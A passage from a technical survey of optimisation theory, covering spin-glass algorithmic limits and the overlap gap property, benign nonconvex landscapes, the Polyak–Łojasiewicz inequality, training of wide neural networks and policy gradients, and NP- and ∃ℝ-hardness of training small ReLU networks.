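As N grows, the maximum of H/N approaches a constant, OPT. Giorgio Parisi derived a formula for it in 1980, and Michel Talagrand published a proof in 2006. The formula involves the *overlap* of two points σ and τ, which is (σ₁τ₁ + … + σ_Nτ_N)/N. Identical points have overlap 1, and corners of the cube that agree in half their coordinates have overlap 0. OPT is the minimum of an expression P(ζ) over nondecreasing functions ζ. Roughly, ζ(t) describes how often two near-optimal points have an overlap of at most t, so it cannot decrease.

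The best known algorithms reach a value called ALG. Huang and Sellke (2021), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses*, define it as the minimum of the same expression when ζ is also allowed to decrease. Minimising over more functions cannot increase the minimum, so ALG is at most OPT, and the two are equal if the best ζ is nondecreasing. An algorithm reaches ALG on the cube by starting at the centre and taking many small steps towards a corner. Each step is at right angles to the previous direction and chosen to raise H as much as possible.

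The gap can be narrow. For p = 4 on the sphere, ALG is about 1.732 and OPT about 1.794, a difference of 3.5 per cent. In spherical models with a single degree p, almost all local maxima have values very close to ALG, so the known algorithms reach about the same value as a typical local maximum. In mixed models, ALG can differ from the value of a typical local maximum.

### The overlap gap property

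A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two solutions above a certain value are either close together or far apart, with no pair at intermediate distances. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses a version that also covers pairs of solutions to two different instances. This version limits *stable* algorithms, whose output changes little when the input changes little.

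Suppose no two good solutions differ in between 20 and 40 per cent of their coordinates, even if they belong to different instances in the following sequence.

1. Draw a random instance, then redraw its coefficients one at a time until none of the original ones is left.
2. Run the algorithm on every instance in the sequence. Neighbouring instances differ in one coefficient, so a stable algorithm's output moves only slightly from one to the next, say by 1 per cent of the coordinates.
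3. Compare each output with the first one. The difference starts at zero. The last instance is independent of the first, and for many problems good solutions to independent instances are far apart, here by at least 40 per cent.
4. If all the outputs were good, the difference would have to get from below 20 per cent to at least 40 in steps of 1 per cent. It would therefore land in the forbidden range, so at least one output is not good.

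David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first used such an argument for independent sets in sparse random graphs. If a graph has n vertices with d neighbours each on average, and d is large, the largest independent set has about (2n ln d)/d vertices, and greedy search finds one about half that size. Gamarnik and Sudan showed that algorithms that decide whether to include each vertex by looking only at a neighbourhood of fixed size cannot exceed about 85 per cent of the maximum (a fraction of ½ + 1/(2√2)). Below that level, pairs of solutions exist at every distance, so the argument no longer works. Later proofs use many solutions at once to lower the limit to one half, which greedy search reaches.

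Algorithms can solve some random problems even when typical solutions form separate clusters. Gamarnik's example is the symmetric binary perceptron, a random constraint problem whose solutions are clustered at every density of constraints, but which algorithms can solve at low densities. The overlap gap property is a stronger condition than clustering because it rules out all pairs of solutions at intermediate distances, not just pairs of typical solutions.

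### Limits for spin glasses, and a model without a gap

Huang and Sellke proved that stable algorithms cannot beat ALG in mixed models with terms of even degree. An algorithm is stable in this sense if moving the coefficients of H by a distance δ moves its output by at most τδ, for a constant τ. For every ε > 0, the probability that such an algorithm reaches ALG + ε is at most e^(−cN) for some c > 0.

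The proof replaces the sequence of instances with a tree of instances. The later two branches separate, the more coefficients their instances share. A stable algorithm's outputs then form a tree that branches without gaps, and in every such tree at least one output has a value no higher than about ALG. *Optimization of random cost functions and statistical physics* (2024) describes ALG as the most extreme value at which solutions can form a tree without gaps.

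The theorem covers gradient descent, message-passing algorithms and Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise), but only if the number of steps, or the running time for Langevin dynamics, stays constant as N grows. For example, it does not apply to gradient descent with a number of steps proportional to N.

The SK model has no gap. Andrea Montanari's algorithm gets within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum in time proportional to N², assuming that the distribution of overlaps has no gaps. That assumption was still a conjecture when Gamarnik wrote in January 2025. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved it at every positive temperature below the critical one, which is the form Montanari needed. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, proved the zero-temperature version with arguments generated by ChatGPT 5.6. The zero-temperature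 result implies that for every u from 0 up to 1, some pair of near-optimal points has an overlap close to u. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof that the quantum algorithm QAOA attains the SK optimum if the number of variables goes to infinity before the number of layers does.

For even p ≥ 4, ALG is strictly below OPT on the cube. Researchers expect the same for every p ≥ 3 and have proved it for large p.

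### Easy problems with an overlap gap

The argument does not apply to unstable algorithms, and some of these easily solve problems with an overlap gap. One example is a system of random linear equations modulo 2, each of which fixes whether the sum of a few variables is even or odd. The difference between two solutions must satisfy the same equations with zeros on the right-hand side. At some densities of equations, such differences involve either very few variables or very many, so the problem has an overlap gap. Gaussian elimination nevertheless solves it in polynomial time.

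Gaussian elimination succeeds because it is not stable. In the system x₁ = b, x₁ + x₂ = 0, x₂ + x₃ = 0 and so on, changing the bit b flips every variable, and elimination computes the new solution just as easily. Researchers mostly set this example aside because elimination depends on algebraic structure and fails as soon as some equations are wrong.

*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) gives an example without such structure: finding the shortest path between two vertices of a sparse random graph. Two different paths that shared about half their edges would create a short cycle near one of the endpoints, and such cycles are rare. Near-shortest paths are therefore either identical or almost disjoint, yet standard algorithms find the shortest one quickly. Deleting one edge of that path can change their output to an almost disjoint path.

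*Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) compares the solutions for two correlated random graphs. The overlap between the shortest-path trees is nearly the same on every draw, but the overlap between single shortest paths varies widely. So whether the argument applies can depend on which output the problem requires.

| Random problem | Best value that exists | Known polynomial-time algorithms reach | Overlap gap? |
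|---|---|---|---|
| Clique, edge probability ½ | 2 log₂ n | log₂ n | yes |
| Independent set, average degree d | 2n ln d/d | n ln d/d | yes |
| SAT with K variables per condition | solvable up to about 2^K ln 2 conditions per variable | on the order of 2^K ln K/K | yes |
| SK model | OPT | OPT − ε | no |
| Spin glass on the cube, even p ≥ 4 | OPT | ALG, below OPT | yes |
| Shortest path, sparse graph | shortest length | shortest length | yes |
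| Linear equations modulo 2 | all satisfied, if solvable | all satisfied | yes |

Li and Schramm also exposed a weakness in earlier bounds for *low-degree polynomials*, algorithms whose outputs are polynomials in the input data. The argument behind these bounds works only if the algorithm succeeds on every instance of the sequence at once, so the bounds excluded only algorithms that almost never fail. Despite the gap, a polynomial of degree about log n/log log n finds shortest paths with probability approaching one. It tests each edge by counting the paths of the right length that use it.

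Early in 2025, Brice Huang and Mark Sellke partly fixed this weakness. They showed that for some problems, including finding the largest clique in a random graph, low-degree polynomials cannot succeed with even constant probability. Their argument works only if the gap is very rarely absent, which may be why it does not apply to shortest paths.

### Detecting signals in noise

A September 2026 result closed a different kind of gap. In MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) radio systems, several antennas transmit at once and the receiver must separate their signals. Let x* be a list of N transmitted signs (±1). The receiver knows a random Gaussian matrix H and observes y = √(ρ/N) Hx* + w, where w is Gaussian noise and ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The natural estimate minimises ‖y − √(ρ/N) Hx‖² over all 2^N lists of signs. This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices.

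With random matrices, exhaustive search recovers x* once ρ reaches about 2 ln N. A given wrong sign fits the data better than the right one with probability roughly e^(−ρ/2), so at ρ = 2 ln N the expected number of such signs is about one or less. The best earlier theorem for a polynomial-time algorithm required ρ = 4 ln N. For N = 1,000, the two thresholds are about 14 and 28.

*Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives a proof, by GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, that a simple local search succeeds from 2 ln N, using about N³ arithmetic operations. The search first computes a linear estimate of x* and rounds it to signs. It then repeatedly flips whichever sign lowers the objective most. With probability approaching one, only a vanishing fraction of the signs is wrong after rounding. Within a region around x*, every point other than x* has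 a flip that lowers the objective, and the search cannot leave the region. The search finds the global minimum because it starts close enough to x*.

This did not break an overlap-gap barrier. Researchers had studied closely related methods since the 1990s, and the theory of message-passing algorithms had already predicted the 2 ln N scale, so only a proof was missing. The problem also differs from maximising a spin glass, because the data contain a hidden solution and help to locate it.

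A hidden solution can be hard to find. In the *planted clique* problem, someone adds edges to a random graph of n vertices so that k chosen vertices are all connected to each other, forming a clique. If n is a million, a planted clique of 50 vertices would be larger than any that arises by chance. But Le and colleagues report that known polynomial-time methods need k to be at least on the order of √n, which is about 1,000 here.

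Gamarnik thinks the limits on stable algorithms for spin glasses and similar problems may well apply to all polynomial-time algorithms, but that a proof is out of reach for now. For random cliques, such a proof would show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the largest clique in every graph.

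## Nonconvex problems with no bad local optima

For spin glasses and for finding large cliques in random graphs, the known algorithms stop well short of the best value. Some other nonconvex problems don't have this gap, because every local optimum is global and every other stationary point has a direction of negative curvature along which an algorithm can escape. Such an objective has a *benign landscape*. Most known examples are statistical problems of recovering a simple hidden structure from data.

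### A rank-one example

Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, analyse a small problem that needs only elementary calculus. Given a symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, find the vector x that minimises

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖².

Here xxᵀ is the matrix with entries xᵢxⱼ, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The gradient is (xxᵀ − M)x and the Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M.

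Let M = diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is then

(x₁(‖x‖² − 4), x₂(‖x‖² − 1)).

At a stationary point, x₁ and x₂ cannot both be nonzero, because ‖x‖² would then have to equal both 4 and 1. This leaves five stationary points.

| Point | Value of f | Hessian | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.25 | diag(−4, −1) | local maximum |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 4 | diag(−3, 2) | strict saddle |
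| (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 0.25 | diag(8, 3) | global minimum |

Since f grows without limit far from the origin, it has a global minimum, which must be among these points. There is no other local minimum.

The same holds for larger matrices. Chi and colleagues assume that the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is greater than the second largest. The nonzero stationary points are ±√λₖ uₖ, where uₖ is a unit eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λₖ > 0. At such a point the curvature along u₁ is λₖ − λ₁, which is negative unless k = 1.

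The stronger this negative curvature, the faster gradient descent leaves the saddle. With M = diag(4, 1), a step size of 1/18 and a start at (0.01, 1), x₁ grows by about a sixth per step and reaches 1 after about 30 steps. With M = diag(4, 3.99), the curvature at the saddle is only −0.01, and the same escape takes more than 8,000 steps, although the landscape is still benign.

Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, warns that a function can be hard to optimise efficiently even if all its local minima are global, as the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function illustrates. Ma therefore assumes that every point with a gradient of length at most ε and no curvature below −τ lies close to a global minimum, within a distance that shrinks like a power of ε. Under this condition, the second-order guarantees for stochastic and perturbed gradient descent imply that these methods find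 an approximate global minimum in time polynomial in the dimension, 1/τ and 1/accuracy.

### Matrix completion

*Matrix completion* means filling in a table from a sample of its entries, such as the ratings that customers of a streaming service have given to films. This is possible only if the table has some structure. The usual assumption is low rank, which means a few numbers per row and per column determine all the entries.

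Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, study the symmetric case M = ZZᵀ, where Z has d rows and r columns. They minimise

f(X) = ½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ)² + R(X),

where the sum runs over the observed entries and R penalises any row of X that grows too long. For d = 10,000 and r = 10, X has 100,000 entries, while M has 100 million. Convex relaxations of the problem have to work with the full matrix, so they need far more memory.

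Their theorem makes three assumptions about the data:

- Chance alone decides which entries are visible, with the same probability p for each. This p must be at least a polynomial in r, log d and the constants μ and κ below, divided by d.
- No row of Z is longer than μ times the typical row length, ‖Z‖/√d.
- The largest singular value of Z is at most κ times the smallest, so no part of the structure is too faint.

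A matrix with a single 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere violates the second assumption. A small random sample would almost certainly miss the 1 and contain only zeros, so no algorithm could recover the matrix.

If the assumptions hold, with high probability every local minimum X satisfies XXᵀ = M. Stochastic gradient descent finds such an X in polynomial time from any starting point. A version of the result still holds when the noise is about as large as the entries, provided p is large enough.

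The proof is short when r = 1 and all entries are observed. Let M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, drop the penalty, and suppose x is a stationary point without negative curvature. Let c be the inner product of x and z.

1. The gradient has zero inner product with x, which gives c² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature along z is ‖x‖² + 2c² − 1, and it cannot be negative. Since c² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3, so c is not zero.
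3. The gradient also has zero inner product with z, which gives c(‖x‖² − 1) = 0. Hence ‖x‖ = 1 and c² = 1, so x is z or −z.

Each step compares sums over the entries of a matrix. If only a random fraction p of the entries is visible, each sum over the visible entries is close to p times the full sum, so the steps still hold approximately. The limit on row lengths helps here by preventing a few entries from dominating the sums.

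Real ratings do not meet the first assumption exactly, because people choose which films to watch and rate. Tables of ratings are also rectangular rather than symmetric, which makes the analysis harder.

Sun (2016), in *When Are Nonconvex Optimization Problems Not Scary?*, proves similar results for other recovery problems, including phase retrieval and dictionary learning. Phase retrieval reconstructs a signal from the magnitudes of linear measurements, without their signs or phases. Dictionary learning looks for basic patterns such that each data point combines only a few of them. The theorems for both problems assume that the data are random.

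Such assumptions are essential even for a single artificial neuron. Ma shows that if the labels come from a neuron with a known increasing activation function, plus noise, then the expected squared loss has only one local minimum. But Safran and Shamir (2017) point out in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that for arbitrary data, the loss of a single neuron can have many bad local minima.

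### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Some nonconvex functions have no saddle points either. In 1963 Boris Polyak found a condition that rules them out and also guarantees fast convergence. A function f with lowest value f* satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality* if there is a constant μ > 0 such that, for every x,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*).

The gradient can therefore be small only where the value is close to the best, so every stationary point is a global minimum.

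Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a three-line proof of convergence. If f is L-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). By the PL inequality, this is at least (μ/L)(f(x) − f*). Each step thus removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining distance to the global value, and after k steps

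f(xₖ) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵏ(f(x₀) − f*).

This is called *linear convergence*, meaning that the number of steps grows with the number of digits of accuracy. With L/μ = 100 and an initial error of 1, reaching an error of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 2,300 steps. The result is weaker with noisy gradients. A constant step size gives linear convergence only down to an error proportional to the step size, and suitably shrinking steps give an error on the order of 1/k after k steps.

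Karimi and colleagues give the nonconvex example f(x) = x² + 3 sin² x, which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, is negative between about 0.96 and 2.19, but its slope is zero only at the global minimum, x = 0. Starting from x = 3, gradient descent with step size 1/8 crosses this region and comes within 0.0001 of the minimum in nine steps.

The rank-one example does not satisfy the inequality, because its gradient vanishes at saddle points where the objective is far above its minimum. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep neural networks also have non-optimal stationary points. The inequality can therefore hold for these networks only in part of the parameter space.

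### Very wide networks

Consider a network with weights w and n training examples. Let F(w) be the list of its n predictions and y the list of correct answers. The squared loss is ℓ(w) = ½‖F(w) − y‖². Its lowest possible value is zero, which it reaches when the network fits every example exactly.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, derive a local PL inequality from the *tangent kernel* K(w). This is an n × n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions. The chain rule gives

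½‖∇ℓ(w)‖² = ½(F(w) − y)ᵀK(w)(F(w) − y) ≥ λ(w)ℓ(w),

where λ(w) is the smallest eigenvalue of K(w). The PL inequality thus holds wherever λ(w) stays above some μ > 0. This requires at least as many weights as examples, since otherwise λ(w) is always zero.

A model with two weights and one training example illustrates this. Let F(w) = w₁w₂ and y = 1. The kernel is then w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin, a saddle point, and the PL inequality holds outside any circle around the origin. The global minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Because this curve bends, the midpoint of two nearby minima has a positive loss, so ℓ is not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimum. Liu and colleagues argue that large networks are typically nonconvex near their minima too, which makes convexity unsuitable for analysing them.

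If the PL inequality holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, with a radius proportional to 1/μ, then the ball contains a perfect fit and gradient descent converges to one without leaving the ball, even if the inequality fails elsewhere. It remains to show that λ is positive at a random start and stays positive throughout the ball.

Width ensures both. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and co-authors proved that, as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel stays fixed during training. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a version for finite width. Their networks have one hidden layer of m *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights of the hidden layer start at random, and the output weights are fixed random signs. If no two inputs are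 parallel, the kernel of the infinitely wide network has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared training error then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t) under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, provided m is at least on the order of

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The argument is consistent, though it looks circular. The kernel depends on which neurons are active on which examples. If the weights hardly move, few neurons switch on or off, so the kernel hardly changes. The error then falls exponentially, and the weights stop before moving far.

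For n = 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and the factors for λ₀ and δ raise the required width further. Liu and colleagues' bound, which covers deeper networks with smooth activation functions, grows only linearly with n but contains a factor of μ^(−(6h+2)), where h is the number of hidden layers. For three hidden layers and μ = 0.1, that factor is 10²⁰. No real network is this wide, so these theorems don't directly explain why training works in practice.

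### Do these proofs describe real networks?

One objection is that training such wide networks barely changes their features, the quantities that the hidden layers compute from the input. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the weights together move a fixed distance, but each one moves only about 1/√m, where m is now the number of weights, or about a thousandth for a million weights. Training then mostly recombines the random features the network started with, whereas networks in practice learn features suited to the task.

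Liu and colleagues reply that the proof only needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay positive, not the kernel to stay fixed. For example, wide networks with a nonlinear output layer satisfy the PL inequality near their initial weights even though their kernels change. They also consider models with about as many weights as constraints, which may be unable to fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent still quickly reduces the loss of these models to some ε if the inequality holds until the loss reaches ε. But they only conjecture that large practical systems behave this way.

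Other work studies networks whose features change during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach analysed such networks in 2018, but their result requires infinitely many neurons. In 2025 Yunwei Ren, Eshaan Nichani, Denny Wu and Jason Lee analysed stochastic gradient descent on finite two-layer networks that learn the neurons of a target network. The trained network learns each target neuron abruptly, at a time that depends on that neuron's output weight, and many such steps add up to a smooth power-law decline in the loss. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal target neurons and a class of activation functions that excludes ReLU.

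A more direct objection is that small networks do have bad local minima. Safran and Shamir generated labels with a target network that sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1. They trained networks of the same form on the expected squared loss over Gaussian inputs. A perfect fit exists because the trained network can copy the target. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of network sizes.

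With six neurons in both networks, 0.3 per cent of runs ended at a bad local minimum. With 20 in both, 94 per cent did. Extra neurons in the trained network made such endings much rarer:

| Neurons in the target | Same number trained | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

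Gradient descent stopped at these points, where the gradient was almost zero and the curvature was positive in every direction. Safran and Shamir then used exact computer arithmetic and bounds on the third derivatives to prove that a true local minimum, with loss above zero, lies within two millionths of each point.

In the bad local minimum with six neurons, five of them nearly match five target neurons, but each also includes about 0.3 of the sixth target's weight vector. The remaining neuron points away from the sixth target.

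The bad minima still have fairly low loss. With 20 neurons, their average loss is 0.033, about 99 per cent lower than the loss of about 3.4 from always predicting the mean.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) partly explain why extra neurons help in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. Adding one neuron turns a bad local minimum into a saddle point, under technical conditions that they checked numerically. The larger network can still have bad minima elsewhere, which is consistent with the 49.1 per cent in the table.

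These findings are consistent with the theorems about wide networks because those theorems concern a finite training set, which a large enough network can fit whatever the labels are. Safran and Shamir's loss is an average over all Gaussian inputs, so no finite network has more weights than examples.

With a finite training set, far fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons can make the landscape favourable. Du and colleagues cite a result by Daniel Soudry and Yair Carmon for networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has at least as many hidden-layer weights as there are training examples, its training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. For 1,000 examples with 100 coordinates each, ten neurons meet this condition. But the loss of a ReLU network also has kinks, where it is not differentiable, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent avoids them.

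*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) cites a proof that linear networks, which replace ReLU with a linear function, have no bad local minima, while shallow ReLU networks do. Training a linear network is still a nonconvex problem, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers, but the network can only compute linear functions of its input.

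### Policies in a finite table

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, these probabilities fit in a table. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the table by gradient ascent on the expected total reward.

This objective is nonconvex, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can stop for a reward of 1 or go on to state B. In B it can turn left for nothing or right for a reward of 10. If it goes on with probability p and turns right with probability q, the expected reward is

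V = (1 − p) + 10pq.

The best policy is p = q = 1, with a reward of 10. But p = q = 0 is a local maximum with a reward of 1. Going on doesn't increase the reward as long as the agent would turn left in B, and since the agent never reaches B, changing q has no effect.

If half the episodes now start in B, the objective becomes ½(1 − p + 10pq) + 5q. Its derivative with respect to q is 5p + 5, which is always positive, so q must be 1 at any KKT point. The derivative with respect to p is then 4.5, so p must also be 1, and the bad local maximum no longer exists.

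Alekh Agarwal and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2019. If episodes can start in every state, each KKT point of the expected reward is a global maximum. They also proved that a policy's expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most C/(1 − γ) times the largest first-order improvement available. Here γ is a discount factor below 1, so rewards k steps ahead have weight γᵏ, and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in the state to the share of episodes that start there. This bound plays the same role as the PL inequality, provided the policy can depend on the full state.

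In practice the table usually contains unrestricted numbers, which a *softmax* function converts into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Agarwal and co-authors showed that gradient ascent on these numbers, with exact gradients and small enough steps, also converges to the global maximum if episodes can start in every state. But their theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

Gradient ascent can take a very long time even when there are no bad local optima. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the agent picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The expected reward is p, and its slope in u is p(1 − p), which is never zero, so there are no bad stationary points. But at p = 10⁻⁶ the slope is only about 10⁻⁶, and gradient ascent with step size 1 needs about a million steps to raise p to ½.

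Here the slow start comes from a poor initial policy. In 2021 Gen Li and co-authors showed that the same thing can happen when all actions start out equally likely and episodes start in every state with equal probability. They constructed problems with S states and at most three actions per state on which softmax policy gradient needs at least on the order of

(1/η) · S^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

steps, where η is the step size and c > 0 is a constant. The states form a chain in which the agent must learn good actions in earlier states before the best actions in later ones look worthwhile. Meanwhile, the probabilities of those best actions shrink, and the longer they shrink, the longer they take to recover. If each wait is the previous one raised to the power 1.5, for example, then waits of 100 and 1,000 steps lead to about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. A benign landscape therefore does not guarantee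 speed, even with exact gradients and a good starting point.

The *natural policy gradient* can be fast on the same landscape because it rescales each step to compensate for small probabilities. In the example with two actions, it raises u by 1 per step instead of by p(1 − p), so p goes from 10⁻⁶ to ½ in 14 steps instead of a million. Agarwal and co-authors proved that, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, this method comes within ε of the best expected reward after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 steps.

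## Where neural network training falls short of a solution that exists

Training can fail to find weights that solve a task even when such weights exist. For some training problems, no efficient algorithm finds them in the worst case. For others, a different algorithm finds a solution easily, but the gradient contains almost no information about where that solution is.

### The best weights for a tiny network

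In 1989 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published one of the first hardness results for training. Their network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights let this network classify every training example correctly.

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, show that one ReLU neuron is enough. The neuron outputs max(0, w·x), and the task is to find the weights w with the lowest squared error on a list of examples. This is NP-hard because it can encode the Set Cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given subsets that together contain every element. Each subset i gets a weight wᵢ, meant to be −1 if the subset is chosen and 0 if not. The training examples then act as constraints:

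- For each element, max(0, 1 + the weights of all subsets containing it) should be 0. Choosing one of these subsets is enough.
- For each subset, max(0, γ + wᵢ) should equal γ, a small positive number. Choosing the subset breaks this constraint and adds γ² to the squared error.

Two extra inputs, with examples of their own, supply the constants 1 and γ. Suppose the elements are a, b and c and the subsets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c}. Choosing the first two gives a total error of 2γ². No single subset covers everything, and leaving an element uncovered adds far more than γ² to the error, so 2γ² is the minimum. In general, the lowest error is γ² times the size of the smallest cover. Goel and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the lowest one.

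The difficulty disappears if a single ReLU can fit the data perfectly, because linear programming can then find the weights in polynomial time. Each example with a positive label y requires w·x = y, and each example with label 0 requires w·x ≤ 0.

With two or more ReLUs, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one exists. The proof for two ReLUs starts from a colouring problem on a *hypergraph*, whose edges can join more than two vertices. The goal is to colour each vertex red or blue so that no edge has only one colour. Each vertex becomes an input and each colour a neuron. For each vertex, there is a training example in which only that input is on and the two neurons' outputs must add up to 1, so at least one neuron must give the vertex a positive weight. For each edge, there is an example in which the inputs for all its vertices are on and the outputs must add up to 0.

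For an edge {a, b, c} with a and b red and c blue, the weights (1, 1, −2) for the red neuron and (−1, −1, 1) for the blue neuron meet all four requirements. If one neuron gave all three vertices positive weights, its output for the edge would be positive. Further examples force both neurons to count positively towards the total, so one cannot cancel the other.

### Exact fits that need irrational weights

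For somewhat larger networks, exact training is probably harder than any problem in NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) prove in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that deciding whether a network can reach a given error is as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations have a real solution. Their network has one hidden layer and no ReLUs, so each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs. A signal is multiplied by one weight on its way into the hidden layer and by another on its way out, so training examples can encode equations of the form xy = 1 as well as x + y = z. Equations of these two forms can express every problem in ∃ℝ.

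Their proof depends on choosing which neurons are connected. If all connections were present, the same instances would reduce to matrix factorisation and be easy. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) remove this limitation in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* by proving the result for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

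With only one output, the problem is in NP. Suppose we know which neurons are active on which examples, and the sign of each output weight. A neuron's contribution then depends only on the product of its input weights and its output weight. If we treat each product as a single unknown, the problem becomes convex. With two outputs, the same input weights are multiplied by two different output weights, so this simplification no longer works.

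Some of the instances Bertschinger and colleagues construct have whole-number data that only irrational weights can fit perfectly. This matters less in practice, because trained networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer and don't need to fit their data exactly. Neither proof shows that approximate training is ∃R-hard. Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why gradient methods train networks better than the solvers that work well on NP-complete problems. This argument is weak, because gradient methods don't find exact optima of the hard instances either.

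### Running-time bounds after 2026

Networks can be trained approximately in time polynomial in the size of the data, but the time grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. If all input and weight vectors have length at most 1, the algorithm of Goel and colleagues comes within ε of the lowest mean squared error for k ReLUs in time 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)), multiplied by a polynomial in the input dimension and the number of examples. It takes a random sample of about k⁴/ε² examples, tries every pattern of active and inactive neurons on it, and solves a convex problem for each pattern. For one neuron and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100 examples and 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. If a perfect fit exists, the exponent grows roughly like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

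Goel and colleagues also gave lower bounds that nearly matched both exponents, but these relied on hypotheses that are now false.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds the best single ReLU, or comes within a fixed multiple of its error | P ≠ NP | stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds a perfect fit with two or more ReLUs, even if one exists | P ≠ NP | stands |
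| Two or more ReLUs with a perfect fit: no algorithm with an exponent that grows more slowly than 1/ε | Gap-ETH | lost its support |
| One ReLU: no algorithm with an exponent that grows more slowly than 1/ε² | densest-subgraph hypothesis | lost its support |

*Gap-ETH*, a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the conditions. Manurangsi, who also co-authored the ReLU results, notes in an October 2026 revision of *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016) that OpenAI's algorithm refutes both hypotheses.

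The densest-subgraph hypothesis fails for the same reason. The problem is to find the largest number of edges among any κ vertices in a graph with N vertices, each with a bounded number of neighbours. According to the hypothesis, approximating this number within a constant factor takes time exponential in N. But a 3-SAT formula can express the exact problem, with one variable for each vertex and edge and a circuit that counts the chosen ones. The formula's size is proportional to N, so the new 3-SAT algorithms solve the problem in subexponential time.

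If a hypothesis is false, the proofs that rely on it fail, but this does not by itself provide a faster training algorithm. For two or more ReLUs, a slightly weaker bound should follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that under this hypothesis, the gap version of 3-SAT still takes nearly exponential time. Combined with the colouring proof, this would rule out running times of 2^((1/ε)^(1−δ)), multiplied by a polynomial in the data size, for any fixed δ > 0. The bound for one ReLU has no obvious replacement, because nobody has shown that approximating the densest subgraph within a constant factor is even NP-hard.

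### Larger networks and hardness for every learner

The NP-hardness results concern finding the best weights for a network with a fixed, small number of neurons. A larger network can avoid this difficulty. If it has more hidden neurons than there are training examples, some choice of weights fits the data perfectly, provided no input appears with two different labels. For sufficiently wide networks, the tangent kernel theorems also guarantee that gradient descent finds such weights.

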